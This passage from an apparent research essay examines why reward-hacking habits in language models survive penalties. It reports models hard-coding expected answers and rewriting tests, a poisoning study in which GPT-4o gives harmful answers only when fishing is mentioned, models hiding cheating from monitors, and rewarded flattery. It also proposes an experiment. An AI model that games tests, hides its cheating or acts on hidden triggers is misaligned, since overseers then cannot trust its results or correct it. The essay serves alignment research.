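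The penalty also reduced cheating on other programming problems, where cheating usually meant writing the expected answers into the program. On the HumanEval problems, 38% of apparently successful answers involved cheating without a penalty, and 15% did with the largest penalty. The penalised model had therefore learned more than to leave certain files alone. But the rate had been 3% before any of this training, so some cheating had still carried over to these problems. The penalised model had also practised cheating less, which could explain the improvement even if it had learned no general rule against cheating.

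Narrow rules are easiest to see in an imitation experiment by Dubiński and colleagues. They trained models on recipes that were poisonous if they contained fish and harmless otherwise. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. The harmless recipes had taught the model to limit its harmful behaviour to contexts related to fish.

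The remedy called inoculation prompting can also create a narrow rule. Developers tell a model during training that an exploit is allowed, so that using it does not imply bad intentions. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) confirms in an independent experiment that learning to hack rewards leads to wider misbehaviour and that inoculation reduces it. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts worded like the original permission could bring misbehaviour back, even when they meant the opposite.

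A low rate of cheating may also be temporary. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that tried to rewrite tests and failed, went back to solving problems honestly, and later succeeded in rewriting the tests. A researcher who ended the experiment during the honest phase would have missed the later cheating. The early attempts had earned no reward, however, so this is not a case of a rewarded habit returning. Penalties based on what a monitor detects may also lead a model to hide its cheating rather than stop.

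The pattern of survival gives some indication of the cause.

| Cause | Where the habit survives | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty is outweighed | In penalised situations, especially where honest work fails | A larger penalty or no reward for the habit |
| Too few alternatives | In penalised situations, at nearly the old rate | Examples in which the alternative succeeds |
| Limited coverage | In situations outside the training | Penalties in more kinds of situation |
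| A narrower rule | In new forms or next to particular cues | More varied examples of what earns a penalty |

None of these causes requires the model to undervalue penalties or learn slowly from them. They also differ from the cause of persistence in rats and people, who didn't know which action had led to the punishment. A GRPO update automatically assigns the penalty to the answer that received it, though not to the particular words responsible.

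### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied the weight of reward against penalty and measured how long an established habit lasts in a language model. Khalifa and colleagues varied the penalty but began it before the habit was established. Beigi and colleagues started with an established habit but did not vary the penalty.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes another design that comes close to testing this. Qwen2.5-7B has to judge whether a user's answer to a simple sum is correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earns 1 point and agreeing with it earns between 0 and 1.5, so flattery sometimes earns more. But the different rewards occur within the same training, with a label that describes how easily the evaluator is swayed, so the flattery doesn't become established before it is penalised.

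The missing experiment could use a harmless habit that is easy to count, such as ending each answer with a certain phrase. In the first phase, the model gets 1 point for using the phrase and nothing for leaving it out, until it uses the phrase in 99% of its answers. In the second phase, the model still gets the point for using the phrase but also gets a 2-point penalty, which the researchers multiply by a different weight in each version of the experiment.

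The policy-gradient formula used earlier for saturated policies gives a prediction, assuming a step size of 1 and an unnormalised reward.

| Weight on the penalty | Net value of the phrase | Updates until its rate falls from 99% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 108 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 216 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 541 |
| 0.5 | 0 | Never |
| 0.25 | +0.5 | Never; the rate rises |

A real network would not match these numbers exactly, but the habit should last longer as the weight falls towards one half, and become permanent at one half or below. An experiment that stopped after 300 updates could not distinguish a weight of 0.6 from one of 0.5.

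With GRPO, penalty weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.6 should all remove the behaviour equally fast, because GRPO's normalisation cancels out the size of the penalty. Researchers would therefore need to run the experiment with and without normalisation. They should also leave out any penalty for diverging from the original model, such as a KL term, or vary it separately.

A comparison group in which the phrase stops earning its point without being penalised would show how much of the decline is due to the penalty. Each weight would also need several training runs, because Prasad's agents often made opposite choices under identical settings.

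To test whether a history of reward matters in itself, the researchers could adapt a method from *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), in which one copy of a model earns rewards that depend on its answers and a second copy receives the same rewards whatever it writes. In the phrase experiment, the second copy could learn the phrase by imitation until both copies used it equally often. If the first copy then took longer to stop using it, the difference could not be due to how often each copy used the phrase at the start.

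The researchers should also count how often the model uses the phrase in kinds of conversation where it was never penalised, and keep counting after the penalty ends. If they remove the penalty but keep the reward, the phrase should return even in a model with no bias, because using it again brings a net reward. Removing both would be a better test of relapse, because the phrase would then bring neither reward nor penalty, and the formula predicts that its rate would stay where the penalty left it.
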